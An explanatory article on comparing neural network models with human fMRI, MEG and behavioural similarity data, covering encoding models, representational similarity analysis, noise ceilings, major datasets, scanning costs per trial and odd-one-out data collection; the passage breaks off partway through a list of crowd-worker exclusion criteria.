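# Human brain and behavioural data for testing how human-like a model is: collection, cost and validity

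## How a model is compared with human data

Researchers test whether an artificial neural network resembles a person in some respect by giving both the same material, such as a set of photographs, and comparing their responses. The human response may be a brain recording, a judgment, or the time a person takes to answer. The model's response is its output or its activations, the numbers its internal units take while it processes the material. A statistical procedure reduces the comparison to a score, which is often the basis for claims that a model is "brain-like" or "human-like". The approach became established in research on how people recognise objects and has since spread to speech, language and film.

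### Four kinds of human data

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons consume oxygen, but brain tissue also releases substances that widen nearby vessels, and the extra blood usually more than makes up for the consumption, so the oxygen level rises. *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* describes this process and says that fMRI provides the most detailed maps of human brain activity of any technique. The scanner returns one signal for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue, and a typical dataset has about 100,000 voxels. Its timing is poor because the blood response takes seconds, while neurons act within milliseconds. The most common form of the signal is also biased toward large draining veins, some distance from the active cells, according to *Initial experiences with Direct Imaging of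 Neuronal Activity (DIANA) in humans*. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic concern in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*. They estimated oxygen consumption alongside the ordinary signal in 40 people, and in about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, consumption moved in the opposite direction. This finding probably matters less for early visual areas than for higher-level regions, because the tasks were mental arithmetic and autobiographical memory, and the classical evidence for the standard relation between signal and consumption comes from sensory cortex.

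Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, millisecond by millisecond, the magnetic fields that electrical currents in neurons produce outside the head. Hari and Parkkonen (2015) note in *The brain timewise* that tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons must act together before the sensors register anything, that currents running in opposite directions cancel, and that slow changes are hard to record. Each sensor also receives a mixture of several sources, so the location of the activity is uncertain in principle. *Localization of MEG human brain responses to retinotopic visual stimuli* explains that a few hundred sensors cannot determine which of a vastly larger number of possible current patterns produced the field.

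Similarity judgments can be collected without a scanner. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the others. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) contains 4.70 million such choices from 12,340 people for 1,854 objects, along with fMRI and MEG recordings of other people looking at pictures from the same collection. Each choice measures how alike two objects are in the context of a third. A dog and a cat seem more alike beside a hammer than beside a wolf, so a stable estimate of their similarity requires many different third items. The choices show which objects people group together, but not when or where in the brain the grouping happens, or by what process.

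A reaction time is the interval between a stimulus and a person's response to it. It gives a measure of difficulty that the answer alone lacks, but it includes the time taken by every process involved, from seeing to moving a finger. The diffusion model is a standard account in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The formulation in *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* splits reaction time into decision time and non-decision time. People partly control the threshold, and a lower one gives faster answers but more errors, so reaction times mean little without accuracy data. Many image networks use the same amount of computation on every picture and have no reaction time to compare, so researchers need a stand-in, such as how evenly the network spreads its output probabilities over the possible answers. *Rapid runtime learning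 by curating small datasets of high-quality items* uses such a stand-in, but notes that even a perfect copy of the human decision process would not match the recorded times exactly, because people also have to plan and make a movement.

### Predicting brain responses from activations

The most common way to compare a network with brain recordings is to fit an encoding model, which maps the network's activations to the measured responses. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. Its fMRI data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each viewed 10,000 photographs in a high-field scanner. Its main model was DINOv3, a vision network that Meta trained on 1.7 billion images without labels.

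They ran the same photographs through the network and stored the activations as a table X, with one row per picture and one column per feature. The brain responses went into a second table Y, with the same rows and one column per voxel. Because the blood response is slow, they took the signal 5.5 seconds after each picture appeared. The fit then looks for a table of weights W that turns X into Y, by making this quantity as small as possible:

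‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises large weights, with a strength set by λ. This is ridge regression, and the penalty matters because features often outnumber stimuli. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second video clips. They had 5,919 features per clip and only 1,000 clips to fit on, which meant nearly six free weights per clip for each voxel. Without a penalty, the regression could reproduce the fitted responses exactly, including their noise, and still predict new clips badly.

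For the same reason, the score must come from stimuli that were not used in the fit. Raugel and colleagues split the photographs into five parts, fitted on four, predicted the responses to the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. For each voxel, they correlated the predicted responses with the recorded ones. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

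The correlation reached 0.45 in the best voxel and averaged 0.09 across voxels. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance the prediction explains, so these figures correspond to about 20% and just under 1%. Before training, the same network already averaged 0.03. In MEG recordings of four people, the correlation was again about 0.09.

The method changes little between types of recording. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) applies it to MEG, to EEG (the electrical counterpart of MEG, recorded on the scalp) and to fMRI at two field strengths, with a separate fit for each person. Films and stories require an extra step because the stimulus continues while the blood response to earlier moments is still under way. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) copy every feature at several delays and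 use the regression to estimate the lag for each voxel.

### Comparing dissimilarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) does without the fitted mapping. It rests on which stimuli produce similar patterns, first in the brain and then in the model. Take photographs of a dog, a cat and a chair. For one brain region, a researcher correlates the pattern of voxel responses to the dog with the pattern for the cat and subtracts the result from 1. The outcome is 0 if the two patterns have the same shape and 1 if they are unrelated. The other two pairs get the same treatment, and so do the activations in one layer of each model. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

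| Pair | Brain region | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| dog and chair | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| cat and chair | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The brain column correlates at 0.95 with Model A and at −0.50 with Model B. Model A separates the animals from the furniture, as the brain region does. Model B groups the cat with the chair, perhaps because both photographs have a white background.

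Researchers usually write each column as a square table, the dissimilarity matrix, with every stimulus along both edges and zeros on the diagonal. Three pairs are far too few for a test, but the number of pairs grows quickly as stimuli are added. *Local learning is all you need* (2026) uses the 515 photographs that everyone in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw, which makes 132,355 pairs for each region and person. This count somewhat overstates the amount of independent data, because each photograph appears in 514 pairs and one odd picture can affect them all. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, therefore estimate the uncertainty of a score by resampling whole stimuli. They also resample people if the conclusion is meant to hold for people outside the study.

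RSA is convenient because researchers don't have to decide which unit in the network corresponds to which voxel. They can also build a dissimilarity matrix from odd-one-out choices, so the same method can compare brain, behaviour and model. However, plain RSA is less flexible than regression because it uses every unit of the network as it stands, whereas regression can give a useless feature a weight near zero. Some researchers reduce this limitation by fitting weights for the features before they compute the matrix, but RSA then needs held-out data, as regression does.

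How closely a model appears to match the brain can depend on the comparison method. Höfling and colleagues scored the same models on the same recordings using both linear prediction and representational similarity analysis (RSA). With linear prediction, the best models predicted a person's brain data at least as well as another person's data did in almost every visual region. They found no comparable saturation with RSA.

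### Signal, noise and repeated trials

If a person sees the same photograph twice, the two brain recordings differ. The part that repeats every time is the signal. The rest is noise, which comes from random variation in the neurons, thoughts unrelated to the picture, and instrument disturbances. A model that receives only the picture can predict at most the signal. Behaviour is also noisy. When Hebart and colleagues showed some people the same three objects again after 16 to 20 other trials, they made the same choice only about 86% of the time.

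The main way to reduce noise is to show each stimulus several times and average the responses. If the noise is independent from one showing to the next, averaging over n showings divides its variance by n. Suppose a voxel has a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 4. On a single showing, signal makes up 20% of the recorded variance. Averaging ten showings cuts the noise variance to 0.4 and raises the signal's share to 1/1.4, or about 71%. Scanner time is limited, so studies tend to repeat the test stimuli most, because the score is computed on them. In the video dataset that Höfling and colleagues used, each person saw the fitting clips three times and the test clips ten times.

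The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on a dataset, given the noise in the data. Researchers estimate it from how well repeated recordings agree, and many divide the raw correlation by it to get a brain score. For example, a raw correlation of 0.30 with a ceiling of 0.60 becomes a brain score of 0.50. A figure of 0.50 in an abstract could be either a raw correlation or a brain score, so readers should check which it is.

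"Signal" in this sense includes more than neural activity. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* that if a scene in a film reliably changes viewers' heart rate or gaze, the effect on the recording repeats across showings and counts as signal. Predicting this effect can raise a model's score.

### Four claims that one score may seem to support

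Published work often uses a score alone to conclude how human-like a model is. Such a conclusion can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The model predicts the data. This needs a score above chance on held-out stimuli, read against the noise ceiling.
2. The model predicts the data as well as another person's data would. This needs the same score computed from person to person.
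3. The model represents stimuli as people do. This needs a match in how stimuli relate to one another, and the match should hold across several measures and brain regions.
4. The model computes as people do. This needs experiments that change the stimulus or disable part of the model, and that test whether human responses change as the model implies.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude from an encoding model's success that some of the information in its features is also present in the part of the brain it predicts. This conclusion is limited, because the regression may have used a small fraction of the network's features, and the rest may have no counterpart in the brain.

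In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that the field adopt the second claim as its standard, meaning that a model should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another. They report that models reach about 90% of that standard on common benchmarks of monkey and human vision, but fall clearly short on fMRI recordings of people listening to sounds. They accept that a model can also pass because the data are poor. With few stimuli or noisy recordings, one person's data predict another's badly, which lowers the standard the model has to meet.

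The third claim depends largely on what "represent" means. Raugel and colleagues define a representation as information that a linear readout can extract, and by that definition an encoding score is direct evidence. They also found that early layers of DINOv3 best predicted early brain responses and later layers best predicted later ones, which a single score could not show. But in their abstract they write of how networks "come to see the world as humans do", which goes far beyond what an average correlation of 0.09 supports.

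In a harder test, Höfling and colleagues used one person's activity in a single visual region to predict every visual region in another person, which gave each region a profile of high and low scores. The profiles were very consistent from person to person. No model reproduced them as well as another person's brain did, and V-JEPA 2, the model family with the highest overall scores, reproduced them poorly for most regions.

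None of this evidence establishes the fourth claim. Two systems can give the same answers by different internal processes, which is why Feather and colleagues look beyond behaviour. Their internal activity can also match while their computations differ. Höfling and colleagues therefore distinguish a model that predicts brain responses from one that explains how the brain produces them. A high score on held-out data is enough for a predictive tool, but they ask for causal tests of an explanation, and benchmark studies rarely include any.

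## Recording fMRI and MEG data, and what it costs

Many comparisons between vision models and the human brain use recordings from a few people who were scanned week after week. To collect this data, a laboratory has to find people who can lie still for an hour, keep them attentive through thousands of pictures, and turn a noisy continuous signal into one response per picture. Doing any of these steps poorly lowers the raw score of every model later tested on the data.

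THINGS-data is a convenient example because Hebart and colleagues recorded fMRI and MEG with nearly the same procedure. Two other fMRI datasets were collected differently. In *A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Allen, St-Yves and colleagues recorded the Natural Scenes Dataset at a field strength of 7 tesla, whereas Hebart and colleagues used a more common 3-tesla scanner. In *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*, St-Laurent, Pinsard and colleagues (2025) showed part of the THINGS picture collection to four people from a larger project, which has about 200 hours of fMRI from each participant across many tasks.

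In the table, a trial is one showing of one image, and a session is one visit.

| | THINGS fMRI | THINGS MEG | Natural Scenes Dataset | CNeuroMod-THINGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Main sessions per person | 12 | 12 | 30–40 | 33–36 |
| Different images per person | 8,740 | 22,448 | 9,209–10,000 | 3,840–4,320 |
| Showings of most images | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Time between image onsets | 4.5 s | about 1.5 s | 4 s | 4.47 s |
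| Trials per person | 11,040 | 27,048 | 22,500–30,000 | 11,700–12,780 |
| Task time per session | about 70 min | about 55 min | 60 min | about 28 min |

### Choosing people and keeping their heads still

Hebart and colleagues accepted only people who had already taken part in studies that required a steady gaze for long periods, and who could commit to the schedule. They used different people for fMRI and MEG so that nobody had seen the pictures before. They planned to record four people with each method, but repeated technical problems used up the time for the fourth fMRI participant, so the team had to cancel and lost a quarter of the intended fMRI data.

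Allen and colleagues chose participants more formally. After telephone interviews, they invited 14 people to a trial session in the 7-tesla scanner and ranked them on six measures of how strongly their brains responded, how well they did simple tasks and how much they moved their heads. The top eight entered the study, and their later recordings confirmed that the ranking had picked people who gave good data. Allen and colleagues say they cared more about data quality than about a random sample of the population. The eight were aged 19 to 32 and unusually good at being scanned, so the dataset may overstate how well a model would predict an average adult's data.

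Head movement matters because a voxel in these datasets is only about 2 mm wide. If the head shifts by that much, the voxel covers different tissue, and a long campaign requires each voxel to cover the same tissue for months. All three teams therefore used head casts moulded to each person. In the THINGS fMRI recordings, the average movement from one brain image to the next stayed below 0.2 mm in every run (an uninterrupted stretch of recording). For MEG, the median shift was under 1.5 mm within a session and under 3 mm between sessions. An MEG cast also requires an MRI scan first, because the cast is made from the person's anatomical image.

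Even with head casts, participants differ in how much they move and how noisy their data are. One of the eight participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset moved more than the others and had a noisier signal. In CNeuroMod-THINGS, the participant who moved least had the highest noise ceiling, and St-Laurent and colleagues think staying still contributed to this.

### Timing, attention and repeated images

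In the THINGS fMRI task, each picture appeared for half a second, followed by four seconds of a fixation cross on a grey background. A session had ten runs of about seven minutes. Each run contained 72 new pictures, 10 test pictures that reappeared in every session, and 10 catch pictures. The new pictures in each session showed one example from each of the same 720 object categories, with different examples each time. Because every session covered all the categories, week-to-week changes in the scanner or the participant's mood can't be mistaken for differences between categories.

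MEG allows a faster pace than fMRI because it doesn't rely on the slow blood response. Hebart and colleagues showed a picture every 1.5 seconds on average, which let them fit all 1,854 THINGS objects into each session. They varied the gap between pictures at random by up to 0.2 seconds because the brain's alpha rhythm, an oscillation of roughly ten cycles per second, could have synchronised with regularly spaced pictures and looked like a response to them.

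People who look at thousands of pictures with nothing to do stop paying attention. To prevent this, participants in THINGS had to press a button whenever they saw a catch picture, in which an image-generating network had blended objects into something unrecognisable. But catch pictures took up 10 of every 92 fMRI trials, and those trials add nothing to a comparison with a model.

The Natural Scenes Dataset avoided that loss with a recognition task. For every picture, the participant pressed one button if it was new and another if it had appeared before, in that session or any earlier one. Every trial therefore supplied usable data. Allen and colleagues also paid bonuses for low head movement and steady responding, and kept a running leaderboard, which they found highly motivating for participants. On average, participants answered on more than 99% of trials. CNeuroMod-THINGS used a similar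 task but added a confidence judgment and changed the button layout at random from trial to trial, so that brain activity from a particular finger movement would not be consistently paired with a particular answer. One participant reported bouts of drowsiness and failed to answer on 1,134 of 12,780 trials, while the other three each missed fewer than 100.

A recognition task also adds memory effects to the recording. St-Laurent and colleagues found lower activity across much of the visual cortex when people recognised a picture from earlier in the same session than when they saw a new one. Averaging the responses to a picture's three showings reduces noise, but it also mixes the response to the picture with the effect of having seen it before. Hebart and colleagues avoided this problem by showing most pictures only once, but this made their estimate for each of those pictures less reliable.

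Their exceptions were the test pictures, 100 for fMRI and 200 for MEG, which everyone saw once in each of the twelve sessions. These pictures provide held-out data for scoring models and repeats for estimating the noise ceiling. Because the repeats are spread over all twelve sessions, their average includes day-to-day changes. In a typical session of the Natural Scenes Dataset, by contrast, 34 pictures appeared all three times on the same day, and repeats that close together can't reveal slower changes. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* reports such changes in the Natural Scenes Dataset, whose recordings extended over a year. Fitting a model on the early sessions and testing it on the late ones would let this drift affect the score.

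### From a continuous signal to one response per trial

The scanner records an image of the brain about every 1.5 seconds, and researchers must first align these images with each other. Hebart and colleagues and St-Laurent and colleagues did this with fMRIPrep, a standard open-source program. It corrects for small differences in when the scanner records each slice of the brain, realigns the images after head movements, and matches them to a detailed anatomical scan. The THINGS pipeline also corrected for distortions in the magnetic field. Allen and colleagues wrote their own procedure, which resamples the data only once in time and once in space, because each extra resampling blurs fine detail.

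Heartbeat, breathing and movement leave traces in fMRI data that alignment can't remove. For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues used independent component analysis, which splits a recording into components, each with its own map over the brain and its own course over time. The fMRI runs yielded more than 20,000 components. Two raters labelled 2,472 of them by hand and agreed 87% of the time on whether a component was signal. The team then separated signal from noise by how much of a component lay at the edge of the brain and how fast it fluctuated. They set cautious thresholds on these two properties to avoid discarding signal. The thresholds kept 98% of the signal components and identified between 61% and 69% of the noise components, depending on the rater.

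The remaining problem is overlap. The blood response to one picture rises and falls over more than ten seconds, while the next picture arrives after about four, so at any moment a voxel's signal is a sum of several responses. The analysis models it like this:

y(t) = Σᵢ βᵢ · h(t − tᵢ) + error

Here y(t) is the voxel's signal at time t, tᵢ is when picture i appeared, h is the typical curve of the blood response, and βᵢ is the height of that curve for picture i. The researcher can use these heights, one per voxel and trial, in an encoding model or a dissimilarity matrix.

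Estimating the response to each picture is difficult because the curves for neighbouring pictures are so similar. Suppose two successive pictures both produce a response of height 1. A little noise can lead ordinary regression to return 2 and 0 instead, because the sum of the two curves barely changes. The ridge penalty used in encoding models counters this. For each voxel, Hebart and colleagues first chose the best-fitting curve from a library of 20 shapes. They then tried a range of penalties, averaging each test picture's estimated response over eleven sessions, and kept the penalty whose average best matched the unpenalised estimate from the twelfth. A design with no repeated pictures can't tune this step. The same repeats later serve to estimate the noise ceiling, and this reuse could in principle make the ceiling slightly too high.

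Allen and colleagues measured how much such steps help by estimating the responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset three times from the same recordings. The first version used one standard curve for every voxel, the second fitted a curve to each voxel, and the third added noise removal and ridge regression. The share of repeatable variance was much higher in the third version than in the first. Their method is available as a toolbox called GLMsingle, which St-Laurent and colleagues used. Anyone who downloads the dataset has to choose among the three versions, and two papers that chose differently may report different raw scores for the same model.

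The steps for MEG are shorter. Overlap is a smaller problem, but timing is critical, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second between the computer and the projector would shift the whole response. Hebart and colleagues attached a light sensor to the display and used its signal to mark when each picture actually appeared. They filtered out very slow and very fast fluctuations and cut the recording into pieces running from 0.1 seconds before each picture appeared to 1.3 seconds after, the earliest the next picture could appear. They then expressed each piece relative to the activity just before the picture. They had planned to track head position continuously, but this made the recordings unstable, so they measured it before and after each run instead. Three of the 275 sensors were faulty and a fourth was too noisy to keep, so the data for one trial are a table of 271 sensors by about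 280 time points.

### Recordings of continuous speech

Long language recordings use hours of continuous listening instead of separate trials. For *LibriBrain* (2025), one volunteer listened to more than 50 hours of audiobooks in a 306-sensor MEG system. Annotations mark when each word and speech sound occurred, so researchers can extract the response to any of them. The dataset holds out whole sessions for testing. This is sensible with continuous speech, because neighbouring moments share the same story, voice and slow sensor drifts, and a random split would put some of them in the fitting data and others in the test data.

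Its successor, *LibriBrain100*, came out in August 2026 with 104 hours of data from 33 people, more hours than any earlier speech MEG dataset it lists. Up to 80 of those hours come from one person. The other 32 people contribute well under an hour each on average, so a model fitted to the whole set mostly reflects one person's brain. MOUS, a Dutch dataset, has the most participants in the same comparison, with 96 people and about 50 minutes from each.

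The Natural Scenes Dataset is still the largest public dataset that pairs high-resolution fMRI with natural images, according to *BrainJanus* (June 2026), which presents a model of brain, vision and language.

### What an hour of scanning costs

Imaging centres publish hourly fees, with a lower rate for their own or federally funded researchers and higher ones for outsiders and companies. At 3 tesla, the lower rate in recent US schedules runs from $425 to $838:

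- CMRR's *Resource Rates*, from the University of Minnesota centre that recorded the Natural Scenes Dataset, list $425.
- The University of Georgia's *Fees* (2025) list $525.
- Baylor College of Medicine's *Pricing Sheet Fiscal Year 2026* gives $580, falling in steps to $415 for users with more than 80 hours.
- UMass Chan Medical School's *Service Rates* give $625.
- Washington University charges $838 at its Center for Clinical Imaging Research.

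A second Washington University price list, *MRI Facility*, gives $690, so the choice of facility within the university can change a scanning budget by almost a fifth. At 7 tesla, an hour costs $650 in Minnesota and $998 at the Center for Clinical Imaging Research.

MEG costs about as much as fMRI. The Martinos Center's *Core Services Fee Schedule* set both at $695 an hour for the year to 30 September 2026. Georgia charges $567 to use a system of the same make as the one used for THINGS. In Britain, CHBH's *MEG Bookings* page lists £421.76 from February 2026 for the University of Birmingham's system.

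The Martinos Center's MEG fee has risen only 4.5% in four years, from the $665 listed in *FY2022 RATES* (2021). Washington University's second facility tells grant applicants to expect increases of about 5% a year. Prices vary far more by type of customer. An outside academic pays $1,001 an hour at the Martinos Center, and a company pays $1,422 for 3 tesla and $1,697 for 7 tesla at the Center for Clinical Imaging Research. An AI company without a university partner should budget with those figures.

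### Cost per trial

A rough estimate of the cost per trial is the number of sessions times the hours booked per session times the hourly fee, divided by the number of trials. The calculation below assumes two booked hours per session. The task took about an hour in most of these datasets, and the remaining time is for positioning the person, setting up equipment and running extra scans. Birmingham sells MEG time in two-hour slots, which suggests the assumption is realistic.

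The main THINGS fMRI recordings took 3 × 12 = 36 sessions, or 72 hours. At $838 an hour, they would cost $60,336, or $1.82 for each of the 33,120 trials. The other rows use the same calculation.

| Dataset | Hourly fee | Sessions | Scanner cost | Trials | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS fMRI | $838 | 36 | $60,336 | 33,120 | $1.82 |
| THINGS MEG | $695 | 48 | $66,720 | 108,192 | $0.62 |
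| Natural Scenes Dataset | $998 | 284 | $566,864 | 213,000 | $2.66 |
| Natural Scenes Dataset | $650 | 284 | $369,200 | 213,000 | $1.73 |
| CNeuroMod-THINGS | $838 | 141 | $236,316 | 50,040 | $4.72 |

These estimates apply present-day scanner fees to past recordings, so they don't show what the teams paid. The plan for the Natural Scenes Dataset was 40 sessions for each of the eight people, which would come to about $640,000 at the higher fee. Four participants completed fewer because of summer absences and the scanner's retirement in November 2019. If everyone had stopped at 30 sessions, the total would be about $480,000.

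The figure for CNeuroMod-THINGS is high mostly because it assumes two booked hours per session. The sessions held only 28 minutes of task, and booking one hour would halve the cost per trial to $2.36. UNF, the Montréal unit that made the recordings, charges its members $550 an hour, presumably in Canadian dollars, which would lower the cost further. *LibriBrain100* has no trials to count, but its 104 recorded hours would cost about $72,000 at the Martinos rate if preparation took no time, and twice that if preparation took as long as recording.

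Cost per trial can also mislead because some trials are more useful for comparing models than others. Counting only the pictures that THINGS participants saw once, and leaving out test and catch pictures, raises the fMRI cost to $2.33 per picture and the MEG cost to $0.75. A picture in the Natural Scenes Dataset, shown three times, costs about $8 at the higher fee. Repeating each picture gives a steadier measure of the response to it, but whether that is worth the extra money depends on the analysis.

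### What the scanner fee leaves out

Staff add to the cost of scanning. A technologist adds $102 an hour at the Center for Clinical Imaging Research, which would come to about $7,300 for the main THINGS fMRI sessions. At UMass Chan Medical School, an hour with a nurse and a technician costs $920 instead of $625. Some centres let laboratories run the scanner themselves, but Baylor College of Medicine charges $500 to train each independent user and requires recertification every year.

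Participant pay is small compared with the cost of scanning. Allen and colleagues paid $30 an hour plus bonuses, and *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (2026) gives the same basic rate, although its only participant was one of the authors. For 568 booked hours, pay comes to about $17,000 before bonuses, or 3% of the scanner cost at $998 an hour. Since a large investment is lost when a participant drops out after twenty sessions, generous pay is probably among the best uses of money in the campaign.

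Each THINGS fMRI participant also spent one or two preparatory sessions on fitting the cast and on localisers, short tasks that find regions such as the one that responds to faces. For three people, these sessions add $5,000 to $10,000. Missed appointments cost money too. Birmingham charges the full fee for a slot cancelled with less than 72 hours' notice on working days, unless someone else takes it, so one absence can cost £844. Georgia bills half the scan time for a no-show, and UNF asks for a week's notice.

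Analysis is probably the largest cost not included in the $60,000 scanner bill for a dataset the size of THINGS. Someone has to label noise components, inspect the reconstructed brain surfaces, trace regions and document the files for other users. One researcher's salary for a year can equal that bill.

### Which choices improve the data

Allen and colleagues offer a way to compare datasets of different quality. They multiply the number of trials by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio of a single trial and call the result equivalent trials. They use the square because averaging four trials only doubles the ratio, so one trial with twice the ratio is worth four. They processed their own data and those of BOLD5000, an earlier 3-tesla dataset with four people, in the same way and found ratios of 0.260 and 0.187:

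- Natural Scenes Dataset: 213,000 × 0.260² ≈ 14,400 equivalent trials
- BOLD5000: 18,870 × 0.187² ≈ 660 equivalent trials

This works out to about 51 equivalent trials per hour of scanning, compared with 12. Cleaner trials and a faster pace each contribute roughly a factor of two to that fourfold gain.

The same rule can be used to test whether a 7-tesla scanner is worth its price. At the Center for Clinical Imaging Research, it costs 19% more than a 3-tesla scanner, so it is worth the extra money if it raises the single-trial ratio by at least 9% (the square root of 1.19 is 1.09). In Minnesota it costs 53% more, so the ratio would have to rise by at least 24%. The difference between the two datasets was 39%, which exceeds both thresholds. However, Allen and colleagues also used carefully selected people and a different task, so this comparison can't show how much of the 39% is due to the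 magnet. A stronger field also distorts the images more, which makes them harder to align.

Screening is better value. Fourteen two-hour trial sessions at $998 an hour came to about $28,000, or 5% of the cost of the main recordings, and Allen and colleagues judge that the data would have been substantially worse without them. Better estimation of single-trial responses needs no extra scanner time and can improve existing recordings. Head casts and a task that keeps people awake also cost little compared with the scanner time that a restless or sleepy participant wastes.

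Showing pictures faster gives more trials per hour, but the responses overlap more and each estimate gets worse. Hebart and colleagues make this point about two EEG datasets recorded with rapid streams of THINGS pictures, in which neighbouring pictures interfere with one another, particularly in higher-level processing.

Other expenses add little to a comparison with a model. The Natural Scenes Dataset includes at least 100 minutes per person of rest with no pictures, which is useful for studying brain networks but irrelevant to an encoding score. Localisers are worth paying for only if the claim concerns a particular region. The pulse and breathing recordings in THINGS fMRI helped the raters label components, but the final rule for removing noise did not use them.

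A higher hourly fee does not by itself mean a better signal either. Washington University's second facility charges 30% less after 5 p.m. on weekdays and 70% less between midnight and 7 a.m. Scanning in the evening probably does no harm if every session takes place at the same hour, and Hebart and colleagues kept each fMRI participant's sessions within two hours of a fixed time of day. The night discount is a worse bargain because participants may be drowsy, and one drowsy participant in Montréal missed a lot.

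## Collecting similarity judgments

Similarity judgments cost far less than brain recordings because people can give them at home in a web browser. Researchers have to choose how to ask for the judgments and make sure the answers come from attentive humans. Both affect how to interpret a match between a model and the judgments.

### Ratings, arrangements and odd-one-out choices

The most direct method is to show people two items and ask them to rate how alike they are on a scale. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 10 items need 45 ratings and 100 need 4,950. In *Inverse MDS*, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) note that people cannot see their earlier answers, so their idea of what counts as "fairly similar" can drift during a long session. Different people also interpret the scale differently, which makes their ratings hard to pool.

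Spatial arrangement is faster because each placement records many judgments at once. The person drags pictures around a screen, putting similar ones close together and dissimilar ones far apart. But a screen has only two dimensions, so it can't represent some sets of similarities accurately. Four equally dissimilar objects, for example, would have to sit at the corners of a pyramid. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore ask people to arrange the full set first and then a series of subsets. An algorithm chooses each subset to cover the pairs with the weakest evidence so far, which are often those placed close together.

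They tried the method on 12 shapes with four people, who repeated the task two to four days later. The dissimilarities from the two sessions correlated at 0.93. *Unfolding mental spaces onto a plane* (Gosselin, Azbane and colleagues, 2024) tested the method against known distances by asking 15 people to reproduce those between the corners of a cube. Their arrangements correlated with the true distances at only 0.61 on average. The paper's own variant, in which people adjust only the distances along marked lines, reached 0.68, but the difference was not statistically significant.

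In the odd-one-out task, picking the item that fits least amounts to picking the most similar pair of the three. People don't have to share a scale or be able to say how similar two things are, an advantage that *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives for using such choices. The disadvantage is the number of possible questions:

| Objects | Pairs | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
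| 12 | 66 | 220 |
| 48 | 1,128 | 17,296 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,854 | 1,717,731 | 1,060,412,604 |

Spatial arrangement has no fixed number of trials. Each item must be placed at least once, and arranging more subsets improves the estimate until the person runs out of time. The method suits sets of around a hundred items, such as the 118 photographs that 20 people arranged for one of the datasets in *Human alignment of neural network representations*.

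Researchers rarely need judgments on every triplet. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used a related task with 30 words, in which people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. 3,600 judgments, 200 from each person, were enough to place the words in a three-dimensional space. Distances in that space predicted 75% of held-out judgments, against 50% for guessing. This accuracy matched the average agreement between people.

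If only certain pairs matter, people can rank them directly. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) had 864 people online put six pairs of faces at a time in order of dissimilarity. The analysis used only the order, so differences in how people spaced the pairs on the screen could not affect the result. Each set of 72 pairs took a person 12 trials.

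### How context and instructions change the answer

How similar two objects seem depends on the other objects in view and on which properties a person attends to. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, give the example of a tomato, a lipstick and a rock. A person could pair the tomato with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

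In pairwise ratings, people judge each pair in a context that the researcher can't see. In arrangement tasks, the other items in the set provide the context, so people may place a cat and a dog closer together once a bird is added. The odd-one-out task deliberately varies the context by changing the third image. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people group them together across many third images. A randomly chosen third image usually has little to do with the other two, so random triplets are good at separating animals from tools but provide little evidence about which of two birds is more like a third bird.

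Instructions also affect people's judgments. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* had separate groups judge the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where one would find them, and built a separate model of similarity from each group's answers. Without such an instruction, people choose their own criterion. One participant in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* arranged pictures by shape, while the others mostly used categories. That participant's arrangement was closer to simple models of image features than to the other participants' arrangements, so a network that matched it well would probably match most of the others badly.

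### The THINGS odd-one-out study

Hebart and colleagues collected their judgments on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw three photographs side by side, without captions, and clicked on the odd one out. The next three appeared half a second later. The instructions did not say what should make an object odd. Each assignment had 20 trials, and workers could do as many assignments as they liked.

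In total, 14,025 workers made 5,517,400 choices. The team checked the data in four batches and removed a worker's choices from a batch for any of three reasons:

- The worker was too fast in at least five assignments, meaning that more than 25% of responses took less than 0.8 seconds and more than 50% took less than 1.1 seconds.
- Over 200 or more trials, the worker's pattern of responses was more repetitive than the normal range, which the team set at the central 95% of workers.
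- The worker gave more than three different ages.

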